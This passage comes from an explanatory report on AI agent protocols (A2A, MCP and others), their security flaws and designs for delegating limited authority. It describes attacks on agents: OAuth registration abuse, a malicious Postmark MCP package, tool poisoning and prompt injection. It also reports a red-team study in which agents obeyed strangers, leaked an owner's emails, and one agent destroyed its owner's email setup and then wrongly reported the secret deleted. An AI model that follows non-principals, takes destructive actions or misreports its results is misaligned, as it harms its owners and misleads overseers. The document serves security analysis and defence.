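Simple software can check this call by comparing "place_order" with a list of permitted tools and 18000 with a limit. For this reason, AGNTCY finds that enforcement currently happens at the MCP server, while the A2A step between two agents "enforces nothing". In the clinic's case, the supplier's agent would eventually call a booking tool such as "book_express", and the supplier could write a rule about that tool. The clinic could not, because the tool is inside the supplier's system, several steps after the clinic's agent sent its message.

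AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, action and resource it means to use, so that the supplier's agent could reject an unsuitable request before starting work. The declaration may only narrow the client's existing permissions, because otherwise any client could gain authority by claiming it. If the clinic's agent declares "check-stock" but the text of its request contains an order, the supplier's agent should refuse or pause. If the clinic's agent declares "place-order" without having that permission, the declaration has no effect. In August 2026 the extension was only a sketch, and no such extension was registered.

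A name alone would not catch the clinic's overspend, though, because "place-order" describes an order of €18,000 and one of €21,500 equally well. The request would also need a standard field for the amount and another for what the amount includes.

### MCP after July 2026

An MCP server receives its calls from a client inside the host. The host is the application that runs the agent, such as a chat program or a company's purchasing system.

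The version dated 28 July 2026 changed much of this. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls it the protocol's biggest update since launch. The main change, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), is a stateless core. Previously, the client and server maintained a session in which either could send requests. Now each request must make sense without the ones before it, so any copy of a server can answer it, which makes servers easier to run in large numbers.

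It also makes a request easier to check on its own, but the clinic's problem was the total across several requests. Suppose a server refuses any single call above €20,000. The clinic's agent orders the goods for €18,000, then books express delivery for €3,500. Both calls pass, although together they come to €21,500. MCP never kept running totals, so the new version removes nothing here. A company that wants to limit the total has to store it in its own software and check it at each call.

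The release also tightened authorisation. MCP relies on OAuth, in which a client presents a token to the server, but servers needed a way to recognise clients that had never registered with them. AGNTCY reports that the new version recommends Client ID Metadata Documents. The client uses a web address that it controls as its name, and the login service fetches the client's details and public keys from that address. The clinic's agent could then identify itself to a new supplier without anyone first exchanging a secret, which removes much of the paperwork that A2A users face between companies. This method identifies the software and the domain behind it, but doesn't establish whether the clinic wanted 400 batteries. AGNTCY adds that the usual OAuth process doesn't tie a token to the purpose of a task or make it expire when the task ends.

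The host is still responsible for obtaining consent, and the protocol cannot enforce this because the server cannot tell whether anyone was asked. The supplier's server receives the same "place_order" call shown above whether a purchasing manager read the details and clicked "approve" or the host never asked anyone. A host that runs agents overnight might reasonably ask for consent once, in advance, for a whole class of calls, and the server would not learn that either.

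The July version makes one part of this more consistent. Servers can now supply small interactive screens, called MCP Apps, that appear inside the host, such as a supplier's order form with a "confirm" button. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement, any action a user starts from such a screen goes through the same audit and consent steps as an ordinary tool call. Tools must also declare their screens so that the host can review them before anything runs. A supplier therefore can't use its own button to bypass the host's checks, though the quality of those checks still depends on the host.

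Support for long jobs is weaker. MCP has an optional Tasks extension, which both client and server must opt in to. The server gives a job a lasting ID, and the job can wait in a state called "input_required", much like A2A's pauses. Mindgard, a security company, compared the specification published on 28 July with the proposals that led to it. An earlier proposal recommended that servers check, on every request about a task, that the client had permission to access that task. The final proposal required the check, but Mindgard reports that the requirement is missing from the published specification.

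This matters if a task number leaks, for instance through a log file. A server that treats the number as sufficient proof would let a stranger read the clinic's order. A careful developer would add the check anyway, but one who implements only what the text requires might not. A2A is stricter. Section 13.1 requires a check on every operation, before any database query that could reveal whether someone else's task exists.

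### ACP, ANP and ERC-8004

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was a rival to A2A until it merged into A2A in August 2025, as Ghumare recounts. It no longer needs separate treatment, although older comparisons still list it.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is for agents that meet on the open internet without a common platform. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, a name that its owner publishes together with a public key, so two agents can authenticate each other without sharing a login service. They can then agree in ordinary language on a message format for the task. With ANP, the clinic would not have to register with every supplier. The supplier would know whose agent had sent the order, but would still have to check whether that agent was entitled to place it.

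ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, deals more with reputation than with messages. It defines three public registries, one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for the results of independent checks. An entry can point to an agent's A2A card or MCP server. The clinic could use the registries to see how earlier customers rated the supplier's agent. But a supplier could open many accounts and praise itself, and the carrier couldn't tell from good ratings who had agreed to pay for express delivery. ERC-8004 leaves payments to other systems.

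### Requirements and adoption

The table leaves out ACP because it is now part of A2A. The A2A entry follows the released text, except where it mentions the draft.

| Protocol | Requires | Permits or recommends | Leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | An Agent Card; authentication and an authorisation check on every request; encryption in production | Signed cards; pauses for authorisation, which agents can pass up the chain; audit trails | Who may order what; the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval (the draft confirms this); a field that names the operation |
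| MCP | A named tool in each call; consent, which the host must obtain | Client ID Metadata Documents; interactive screens and long-running tasks as extensions | How a server could know that anyone consented; limits across several calls |
| ANP | Decentralised identifiers for agents | Negotiation of a message format | Whether an identified agent may place a given order |
| ERC-8004 | Registration of an agent's identity on the blockchain | Public feedback; independent checks | Payment; whether an agent's advertised skills are real |

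MCP is by far the more widely used of the two main protocols. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had quadrupled that year, to more than 400 million. Automated systems download the same package again every time they rebuild a program, so this figure is not a count of users, but the growth is still hard to explain without a large increase in real use.

The figures for A2A mostly measure support, and a company can support a standard without using it. The number of organisations backing A2A roughly tripled in its first year, according to the Linux Foundation, and by April 2026 more than 22,000 developers had bookmarked its main GitHub repository. Ghumare put that number at about 25,000 by late August. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. That is a small group, but the contrast with A2A's 150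 supporters suggests that many of them have yet to use it in their own products.

These totals also do not separate agents that communicate within one company from agents that deal with another company's agents. The clinic's questions about authority and payment are hardest between companies. Eon's account of running agents in production is useful, but all three agents that Eon put behind A2A were its own.

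## What goes wrong when agents can connect but nobody governs the exchange?

The clinic overspent even though every message was valid. Most failures that researchers have documented between connected agents are of other kinds and need different remedies.

Security guides usually sort failures by type of weakness. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), for instance, has categories for improper authentication, missing access control and failure to separate instructions from other input. This helps engineers find weaknesses, but it doesn't identify who should fix them. Sorting by cause separates cases where access control is missing because the specification never required it, because a programmer left it out, or because the company never decided who should have access.

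| Cause | What it means | How it could happen in the clinic's order |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the protocol | Software that follows the specification exactly is still unsafe | The specification lets anyone who has the order's task number read the order |
| Faulty implementation | A developer breaks the specification or uses it carelessly | The supplier's server skips a required access check |
| Deceived or mistaken agent | The agent misjudges a fact, a request or a person | The clinic's agent believes a stranger who claims to be the purchasing manager |
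| Missing rule or supervisor | Nobody has decided whether the exchange may happen, or nobody checks | Nobody has said whether the €20,000 limit covers delivery |

In the strict sense, a governance failure is one caused by a missing rule or supervisor. If the term included everything a careful enough supervisor might have caught, such as bad code or a deceived agent, it would cover almost any failure. A better test is whether someone who inspected the specification, the software and the agent's decisions would find a mistake in any of them. If they would find none, as with the clinic's order, the failure is one of governance. Many real cases have two causes, and it then helps to ask what would still go wrong if one of them were fixed.

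### Flaws in the protocol

The early internet had a flaw of this kind because TCP/IP, the protocols that carry its traffic, gave computers no way to verify a message's stated source address (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). A computer could follow the rules exactly and still take commands from an impostor. The designers had expected a small community of academics who trusted one another. That expectation ended in November 1988, when a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled over 6,000 computers. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security is harder to add once a protocol is in wide use, because new versions must keep working with old ones and nobody gains much by switching first.

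MCP also started with little security. Its first version, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, according to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A March 2025 revision made OAuth the required framework for authentication over the web. More than a year later, Zhou and colleagues reported that 3,233 of the 7,973 live servers they found, about 41%, still let anyone use their tools without logging in.

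Most of the open servers they looked into were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one let anyone who connected query over 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and had left out the login by mistake, so this was an implementation error. The missing requirement in the 2024 specification, by contrast, was a protocol flaw, as is the missing access check that Mindgard reported in MCP's Tasks extension.

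Tool names are a less clear case. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) object that MCP clients recognise servers by name and description, without cryptographic proof of who runs them. If the clinic's agent is connected to both the supplier's server and an impostor's, and each offers a tool called "place_order", the order could go to the impostor. They tested this by connecting several servers and measuring how often a client ran the wrong provider's tool under different selection rules. They blame the protocol for not requiring a check on the provider. But a client can track which server each tool came from and let its owner approve servers one by one, so careful developers can avoid much of the problem.

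The same paper compares MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora (a protocol in which agents negotiate their own message formats) on twelve risks. It scores each risk from 1 to 3 for likelihood and from 1 to 3 for impact, then multiplies the two scores to get a rating. A weakness that is easy to exploit (3) and does moderate damage (2) scores 6, which counts as high, while a score of 3 or 4 counts as medium. Anbiaee and colleagues are concerned that A2A access tokens have no strict time limit and often grant more access than a task needs. A token that the clinic's agent obtained for one order might still work a month later, and might also open the clinic's past invoices. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in A2A, because the login service that issues the token can set its own expiry date and limits.

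Anbiaee and colleagues based these ratings on specifications and design documents because the protocols were too new to have much of an incident record. A "high" rating therefore reflects their judgement of how easily something could go wrong, not how often it has.

### Faulty client registration

The most striking number in this field comes from the same survey of MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues found that 96.6% of the servers they tested had a flaw in client registration, the step in which a client introduces itself to a login service. Registration is the start of a longer process:

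1. The client registers with the login service and gives a return address.
2. The user logs in and approves the client.
3. The login service sends a short-lived code to the return address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.

Dynamic client registration lets software register with a login service without a person there approving it. If the service accepts any return address from anyone, an attacker can register their own and persuade a user to approve the request. The service then sends the authorization code to the attacker. The clinic's purchasing manager, for example, might click a link, see the supplier's genuine login page, and approve a request that lets the attacker order in the clinic's name.

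Zhou and colleagues looked for servers using two search engines that index devices and services on the internet, then sent each candidate an opening MCP message to check whether it responded correctly. They narrowed the results in several steps.

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the search engines | 28,715 |
| Live MCP servers | 7,973 |
| Servers that use OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that advertise dynamic registration | 1,118 |
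| Servers tested | 119 |

The last step removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no login, 7 that behaved abnormally, and 573 that the team could not test, including 316 blocked by corporate access controls. The team then connected to the remaining 119 through an ordinary coding assistant, recorded the traffic, and sent altered requests to see what each server would accept. Their software raised 379 alerts, and the team confirmed 325 of them by hand. They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

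All 119 servers had at least one flaw, and 115 had a flaw in client registration. Of those 115, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous client. On 72 servers, the approval page did not show the user the return address, so even a careful purchasing manager could not have noticed that it belonged to a stranger.

Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offer dynamic registration, the feature most likely to have this flaw, because they could not automate the tests for the rest. The 96.6% therefore does not apply to all MCP servers, or even to all of those with a login. The sample excludes the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration, and servers behind corporate controls, which are probably better protected. The attack also requires a user to click and approve.

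Ordinary websites also do badly on such tests. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP servers looked worse on one safeguard, PKCE, which ties an authorization code to the client that requested it so that a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it. PKCE could be weakened or skipped on 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the providers that supported it in the earlier study. The two teams used different tests, so the gap is only suggestive.

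These are faulty implementations, but the specification made them likely. It recommended dynamic registration from March 2025 and, according to Zhou and colleagues, did not require restrictions on return addresses. Developers seem to have built the minimum needed to connect, often using ready-made login software with dynamic registration switched on. In July 2026, two months after the study, Model Context Protocol's maintainers deprecated dynamic registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. They have kept it working for older software but will remove it in a future version. Servers that already have the flaw will keep it until their owners fix it.

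Servers that pass requests on to another service, as 81 of the 119 did, can also mix up one client's consent with another's. When a user approves such a server, the other service records the approval. If an attacker's client later makes a request through the same server, the other service may apply the earlier approval and not ask the user again. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires these servers to obtain separate consent for each client and to show the user where the access token will go. A server that skips these steps is implemented incorrectly, however good the clinic's own spending rules are.

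### The dispute over launching local servers

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer, where the host application starts each one by running a command from a configuration file. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* criticised MCP's official software kits for running whatever command they receive. SecurityWeek reports that the command runs even if it does not start an MCP server. An outsider who can influence the configuration can therefore run programs on that computer.

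OX Security, which sells security software, called this an architectural flaw that every developer who uses the kits inherits. Its researchers told ITPro, in *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, that they had run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers. They also listed ten entries in CVE, the public register of software flaws, although one of the numbers appears twice. OX Security's figures of over 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations are estimates of exposure, not counts of attacks. A program that uses the kits is in danger only if outsiders can reach its configuration.

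The company wanted Anthropic to change the kits. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, lists its four proposals:

- run only servers declared in a manifest, instead of arbitrary commands;
- block high-risk programs by default;
- make developers explicitly switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can include changeable parts;
- have marketplaces verify who wrote each server.

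OX Security says Anthropic declined because the behaviour was expected, the default was secure, and developers were responsible for checking input. MCP's published rules follow the same reasoning. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kits do not try to protect one side from the other. That duty falls on the host application. If it offers one-click installation, it must show the user the full command, warn that it is dangerous, and wait for explicit approval.

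Anthropic has the better argument about where the vulnerability lies. A function meant to start programs has to start the one it is given, and the listed products were vulnerable because they let outside input reach that function. In one of OX Security's own examples, an attacker could get around a product's list of permitted commands, so a similar list in the official kits would not have been a complete fix. OX Security has a stronger case that the kits should change anyway. When many separate teams make the same mistake with the same kit, a compulsory opt-in would probably prevent some of the mistakes with little extra work, and only the kit's maintainers could add it for everyone.

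The vulnerabilities therefore came from faulty implementations, with an unhelpful default in the kits contributing, and not from the messages that MCP defines. In the coding tool Windsurf, a deceived agent was also part of the cause, because hidden instructions could trigger the problem without the user doing anything. OX Security also submitted a malicious test entry to 11 MCP registries, the directories where developers look for servers, and 9 accepted it. This was a governance failure, because nobody at those registries effectively checked the entry before accepting it.

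### The Postmark impostor

In September 2025, a criminal took advantage of unchecked software. Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. It maintained the code for an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, a public library from which developers install JavaScript packages. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that someone copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name, "postmark-mcp".

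The first 15 versions of the Postmark-MCP package worked properly and gained users' trust. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. The copied emails could include invoices, customer data and password reset links, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Developers had downloaded the package 1,643 times before npm removed it. The download count is a poor measure of the harm because it includes the harmless versions, and a single installation at a busy company could leak thousands of emails.

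Nothing in MCP failed here. The agents sent the emails that their users wanted, and the server, as its author intended, added the extra recipient where the agents couldn't see it. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, complained that AI assistants obey such tools without question, but even a more suspicious assistant would have seen nothing wrong. The attacker deceived the people who installed the package. Idan Dardikman, a founder of Koi, told ITPro that servers like this don't appear in companies' software inventories and skip the risk assessment that other vendors go through. This was a governance failure because companies had given an outsider's software access to their mail without making anyone responsible for approving or supervising it.

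It is harder to say what kind of supervision would have worked:

- A check on the publisher would have caught the package at version 1.0.0, because it did not come from Postmark.
- A single review of the code would have passed any version up to 1.0.15.
- A review of every update might have caught the new line, if the reviewer read it carefully.
- A filter on the company's own mail system would probably have missed the copies, because, as Dardikman pointed out, such servers bypass email gateways.

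A company could have had an approval process and still lost its mail. Anbiaee and colleagues call this pattern a "rug pull" and warn that it can happen over A2A too. The supplier's agent could behave well for fifteen orders and start padding its invoices on the sixteenth, while its Agent Card keeps the same valid signature.

### Agents that took orders from strangers

The cases so far mostly concern software. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents deal with many people and with each other. They set up six agents with chat access, file storage and, as far as they could get it working, email. Four ran on the language model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it. The researchers did not restrict the agents' tools and let the agents edit their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers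 then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

Some failures involved no trickery. The two Claude-based agents, Doug and Mira, listed files, moved data and ran commands when people other than their owner asked. This happened because no rule reserved those tools for the owner.

In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash that a matter was urgent and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Ash was deceived, but the mail system also lacked a rule to release messages only to the owner, which would have prevented the disclosure despite the deception.

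In a different kind of mistake, an agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in one of its owner's emails, but sent the whole email unredacted when the stranger asked for that instead. The email included the number, a bank account and medical details, though the owner and the data were fictional. The agent had treated the number as confidential but failed to apply the same judgement to the email containing it, so this was mainly the agent's mistake.

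In the most instructive case, a researcher who did not own Ash told it an invented password and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its entire email setup, asked the researcher twice to confirm, and went ahead. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software. Ash was mistaken about what the reset would do. It had also paused twice for permission, as a cautious designer would want, but both times it asked the person who had made the request. Nobody had specified who could approve the destruction of the owner's property. A clinic that relies on A2A's pause for authorisation has to decide who can give that approval, since the protocol does not specify it.

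Ash later described the incident outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and someone else's agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The accusation was wrong, since the password was invented and its supposed owner had asked for the deletion. Ash's owner had no obvious way to contest the entry, which later disappeared.

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. Agents refused to help forge emails, resisted some manipulation, and in one case coordinated with each other over a suspicious request. The researchers designed the study to find out whether serious failures were possible, and say they did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. Twenty experts trying to break an agent will find more failures than ordinary customers would. The agents communicated by chat and email, so the study doesn't directly test A2A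 or MCP, and newer models may behave differently.

The study also did not compare agents with and without a rule. A mail system that responded only to the owner would probably have protected the 124 records. An instruction in the agent's prompt might not have, because a persistent stranger could argue with the agents, and the agents could rewrite their instructions. To measure the difference, researchers would have to give the same agents the same requests under each arrangement.

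### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often connected agents fail in ordinary use. To calculate a rate, researchers would need the number of harmful exchanges and the total number of exchanges, and companies publish neither. The available percentages don't measure this rate. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite a survey that found tool poisoning, in which a tool's description misleads the agent that reads it, in 5.5% of 1,899 MCP servers. Some of those servers may never be used, so the figure doesn't show how often exchanges cause harm. Studies may also miss many servers. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about nine times the number of live servers in the registration study.

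Missing rules are probably the most undercounted cause. Security researchers look for software flaws and have a standard way to report them through the CVE system, but that system doesn't cover a company's failure to decide whether a spending limit includes delivery. If the clinic noticed its extra €1,500 at all, it would probably record it as a disputed invoice, and no one who studies agents would hear of it.

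## How can an agent show that it is allowed to make a request?

Ash, the agent that wiped its own email setup, asked for confirmation twice, but from a stranger. The supplier's agent has a similar problem when it receives an order for 400 batteries. It needs to know which agent sent the order, whom that agent acts for, and what that agent may do in this task. Existing credentials can identify the agent and its principal fairly well. The agent's authority to place this order is harder to establish because it depends on a decision made inside the clinic.

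Authentication checks an agent's identity, while authorisation checks its permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. They reviewed 89 sources, looking for systems in which people can trace each important action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three.

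### Which agent, and for whom?

"Which agent" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent, and the workload, which is one running copy of the software. The clinic's purchasing agent might run as fifty copies on a language model that thousands of other firms also use. The supplier would learn almost nothing from the model's name, and the identity of a single copy would mainly help the clinic find out which one had malfunctioned. For an order, the supplier mostly needs to identify the configured agent and link it to the clinic.

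An access token can provide that link. If the token is a signed document, the supplier's server checks the signature, the expiry date, and whether the login service issued the token for this server. One field identifies the account the agent is acting for, and another, called "act" for actor, can identify the agent.

A verifiable credential does similar work without a shared login service. It is a statement about its holder that an issuer has signed, and the agent could use it like this:

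1. The clinic signs a statement that whoever controls a certain cryptographic key is its purchasing agent.
2. The agent shows the statement to the supplier.
3. The supplier checks the clinic's signature and sends the agent a random number.
4. The agent signs the number with its private key, which shows that it is the holder and has not just copied the statement.

The supplier still has to know the clinic's real public key, as with signed Agent Cards.

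Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the clinic's purchasing agent and its rota-planning agent share a key, the supplier can't tell which of them placed an order, and the clinic can't revoke one agent's access without revoking the other's. Other companies let an agent use an employee's login, which makes the agent look like the employee.

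An order can be unauthorised even if the agent has a valid credential of either kind. A token with the scope "place orders" doesn't limit their size, and a statement that the agent does the clinic's purchasing doesn't show how much it may spend today. Adding the clinic's €20,000 limit to either document would help, but a document signed on Monday can't show what the agent has spent since.

An agent can also use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a member of staff with no purchasing rights asks the clinic's agent to order a coffee machine, and it does so under its own €20,000 authority. The order looks legitimate to the supplier because the agent and its token are genuine. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, as a version of this problem,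 because the agent follows the hidden instructions using the user's authority. The agent therefore needs to track whose request it is carrying out, as well as which permissions it holds.

### Passing on less authority than one has

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, it has to hand over some authority too. Scope attenuation is the rule that each step of a delegation chain may narrow this authority but never widen it. If Aₙ is the set of actions that the agent at step *n* may take, the rule is:

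Aₙ₊₁ ⊆ Aₙ

An agent may pass on to the next agent only permissions it already has, and it usually shouldn't pass on all of them. For the clinic's order, each row below shows what the holder may commit the clinic to pay for.

| Step | Holder | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clinic's purchasing manager | Supplies and their delivery, up to €20,000 per order |
| 1 | Clinic's agent | Order 0417 and its delivery, up to €20,000, until 9 June |
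| 2 | Supplier's agent | Delivery of order 0417, up to €2,000, until 9 June |
| 3 | Carrier's agent | Delivery of order 0417 by this carrier, up to €2,000, until 9 June |

The carrier's agent now tries to add express service for €3,500. It sends the charge and its credential to the clinic's ordering system, which checks the chain and refuses the charge because it exceeds the €2,000 limit. The carrier has not set off, and the clinic owes nothing for delivery. The carrier's agent can offer a slower service, the supplier can pay the difference, or the agents can ask the manager to raise the limit, for instance through A2A's authorisation pause. The supplier's agent could not have avoided this by giving the carrier a €4,000 limit, because the same check would have found that €4,000 exceeds the supplier's agent's own limit of €2,000.

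All of this works only if the carrier sends the invoice before it sends the lorry. Otherwise, the clinic again has to dispute a bill after the fact. The firms also have to agree beforehand that a charge without a valid credential does not bind the clinic.

The subset rule does not limit total authority when a chain branches. Suppose the supplier's agent splits the delivery between two carriers and gives each authority for €2,000. Neither carrier has more authority than the supplier's agent had, so the rule holds at every step, yet together they can charge €4,000. As with separate MCP calls, someone has to keep a running total. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment an agent acts as the two main unsolved problems.

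Simultaneous requests can exceed a spending limit even when the system checks each one against it. If two carriers each ask for €1,500 at the same moment, and the clinic's system looks up the remaining €2,000 for both before subtracting either amount, it approves €3,000. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes Bounded Agents, which keeps budgets and a history of actions. Its guarantee holds only if the system decides on requests one at a time. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the money before approving a request. The first request would reserve €1,500, and the second would fail because only €500 was left. They are executives of ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the technique is standard in databases. One party must hold the balance, though, and in a chain of separate companies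 it isn't obvious which one should. For charges to the clinic, the clinic is the natural choice.

### Expiry, revocation and binding to a task

Authority should also end, most simply through an expiry date after which every server rejects the credential. The clinic can revoke the credential sooner, for example when the purchasing manager cancels the order on 3 June. But if servers check only the signature and expiry date, the carrier's credential will keep working until 9 June. To prevent this, the clinic can have servers check the credential's current status at each use, which adds a delay and fails if the clinic's system is down. Or it can issue credentials that last ten minutes and stop renewing them after a cancellation, so that a cancelled credential works for ten minutes at most. A ten-minute credential may be good enough for a €20 charge, while a live check seems worth the trouble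 for a large transfer.

Revoking authority may still not stop work that has already started. Zhou and Zhang warn that a delegated agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed its plan, and that an agent may repeat an operation because it was never told whether the first attempt succeeded. A cancelled delivery could therefore still arrive, or arrive twice. The clinic's system should check authority again when a delayed action takes effect, and detect repeated requests.

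Binding a credential to a task prevents its reuse for another task. The order number in the table does this, so the carrier's agent can't use its authority from order 0417 on next month's order. Blackburn and colleagues go further and bind each payment approval to a digest, a short code computed from the payer, payee, amount, fees and other details. Changing €2,000 to €3,500 produces a different digest, so the approval no longer matches. Each approval also works only once. This gives tight control over a payment whose details are final, but it would not suit an agent that is still comparing carriers, because the details aren't known yet.

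### Three ways to record the chain

The main designs differ in where they keep the chain and who enforces the narrowing.

**Nested actor claims.** OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, lets an agent trade its token for a new one that identifies the next agent. Each exchange can place the previous actor inside the new one:

```
{
  "sub": "clinic-purchasing-department",
  "scope": "charge_delivery",
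  "exp": 1780999200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "carrier-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "supplier-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "clinic-agent" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one making the request, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. An auditor can read the whole chain of actors from this token. But under the standard, the server decides using the token's main fields and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. Nesting the actors therefore doesn't narrow what the token permits, so the login service has to do that when it issues each new token. The clinic, the supplier and the carrier also need login services that trust one another.

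**Tokens that holders can only narrow.** Google researchers published a design called macaroons in 2014. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add conditions. The clinic starts with a secret key *k* and computes a code over the token's identifier. Each new condition produces a new code from the old one:

- s₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order 0417 only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "delivery charge at most €2,000")

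HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the right key but infeasible to run backwards. The supplier's agent adds a condition by using the code it holds as the HMAC key, without contacting the clinic. The carrier's agent receives the conditions and s₂. To remove the €2,000 limit, it would need s₁, which it can't work out from s₂. The clinic's system, which knows *k*, recomputes the codes and checks the charge against every condition.

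This enforces attenuation mathematically, since a charge has to satisfy the old conditions as well as any new ones. However, only someone who knows *k* can verify the token, so the carrier has to ask the clinic whether it is valid. Related designs with public keys avoid this. A basic macaroon also doesn't record who added a condition. Zhou and Zhang describe two newer designs for agents. CAPMAS uses macaroons and selects permissions by matching them to the meaning of the task, while AIP binds signed credentials to particular calls. They caution that a language model may be choosing the initial permissions. If the model sets a limit too high, the cryptography would preserve that limit.

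**Authorisation graphs.** In this design, a shared database stores who has delegated what to whom, and software consults it at each request. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build on a system of this kind that Google developed. They write the basic check as:

Check(*u*, ℓ, *o*) = *u* ∈ Users(*o*, ℓ)

User *u* may make a request about object *o* if *u* has the required relation ℓ to *o*. For instance, the carrier's agent might have the relation "may charge delivery to" with order 0417. The software checks this by following links from the order through the clinic's agent and the supplier's agent to the carrier's agent. A link can have conditions, such as a €2,000 limit, and the software ignores any link whose conditions are not met at the time of the check.

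Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, object to tokens because a token's contents stay fixed once it is issued, while an agent's circumstances change. In a graph, the clinic can withdraw authority by deleting a link. VERA, another design in Zhou and Zhang's survey, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority still leads to it. If two departments of the clinic had each authorised the same carrier, one could withdraw its authorisation without stopping the other's delivery.

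A graph works best inside one company. When companies share one, the supplier may not want the clinic to see its list of carriers, and the clinic may not want the supplier's links to change the clinic's permissions.

| Design | Where the chain is | What stops an agent from widening authority | Withdrawal before expiry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested actor claims | Inside the token | The login service, if it applies the rule | Status check or short-lived tokens | Published standard; ordinary OAuth tokens are in wide use |
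| Narrowing-only tokens | Conditions inside the token | Cryptography | Status check or short-lived tokens | Older technique; versions for agents are research designs |
| Authorisation graph | Shared database | Rules that the database applies at each check | Delete a link | Working software exists; the extension for agents is a research design |

A company could combine them, for instance by using a token to identify the agent and a graph to look up its current authority.

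### What companies can use now

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards and guidelines for use with agents. They judged only one, SPIFFE with the related WIMSE work, ready for production. It gives each running copy of a program a short-lived certificate, which proves that a trusted program is making the request but includes no permissions. They rated OAuth 2.0, MCP and A2A as partial solutions. OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several steps. An architecture draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, still had unfinished security sections.

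A clinic could therefore give its own agent a limited token today, and could probably enforce a €2,000 delivery limit by having its ordering system check every charge. But it could not count on an unfamiliar carrier's software being able to process a chain of credentials from two other companies.

Tests of these designs mostly cover correctness and speed. Ibrahim and Li prove that their additions preserve existing access rules and that the resulting checks on agents are sound. They also measure how much time the additions take on large synthetic sets of permissions. These results can help an engineer choose a system, but tests on synthetic permissions can't show whether a real purchasing department would set sensible limits.

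Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should cover both what an agent did and what it could have done without authority. Suppose the carrier's agent charges €1,500 in each of a hundred trials but holds a credential for €20,000 throughout. A tester who looked only at the charges would count every trial as a success and miss that the agent could have overcharged.

### Permitted actions that serve no purpose

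An authorized request can still waste the clinic's money. Suppose the carrier's agent charges €1,900 for express service when the clinic has enough batteries for a month. The credential is genuine, the amount is below the limit, and the order number is right, but the clinic didn't need express service. The clinic's own agent could make a worse mistake by ordering 400 batteries that don't fit the clinic's equipment.

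No signature can rule this out, because the clinic signed a description of permitted actions that only partly captures its purpose. Otsuka and colleagues write that no current technology can verify an agent's intent. They add that a credential can establish what an agent is but can't guarantee its behavior, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

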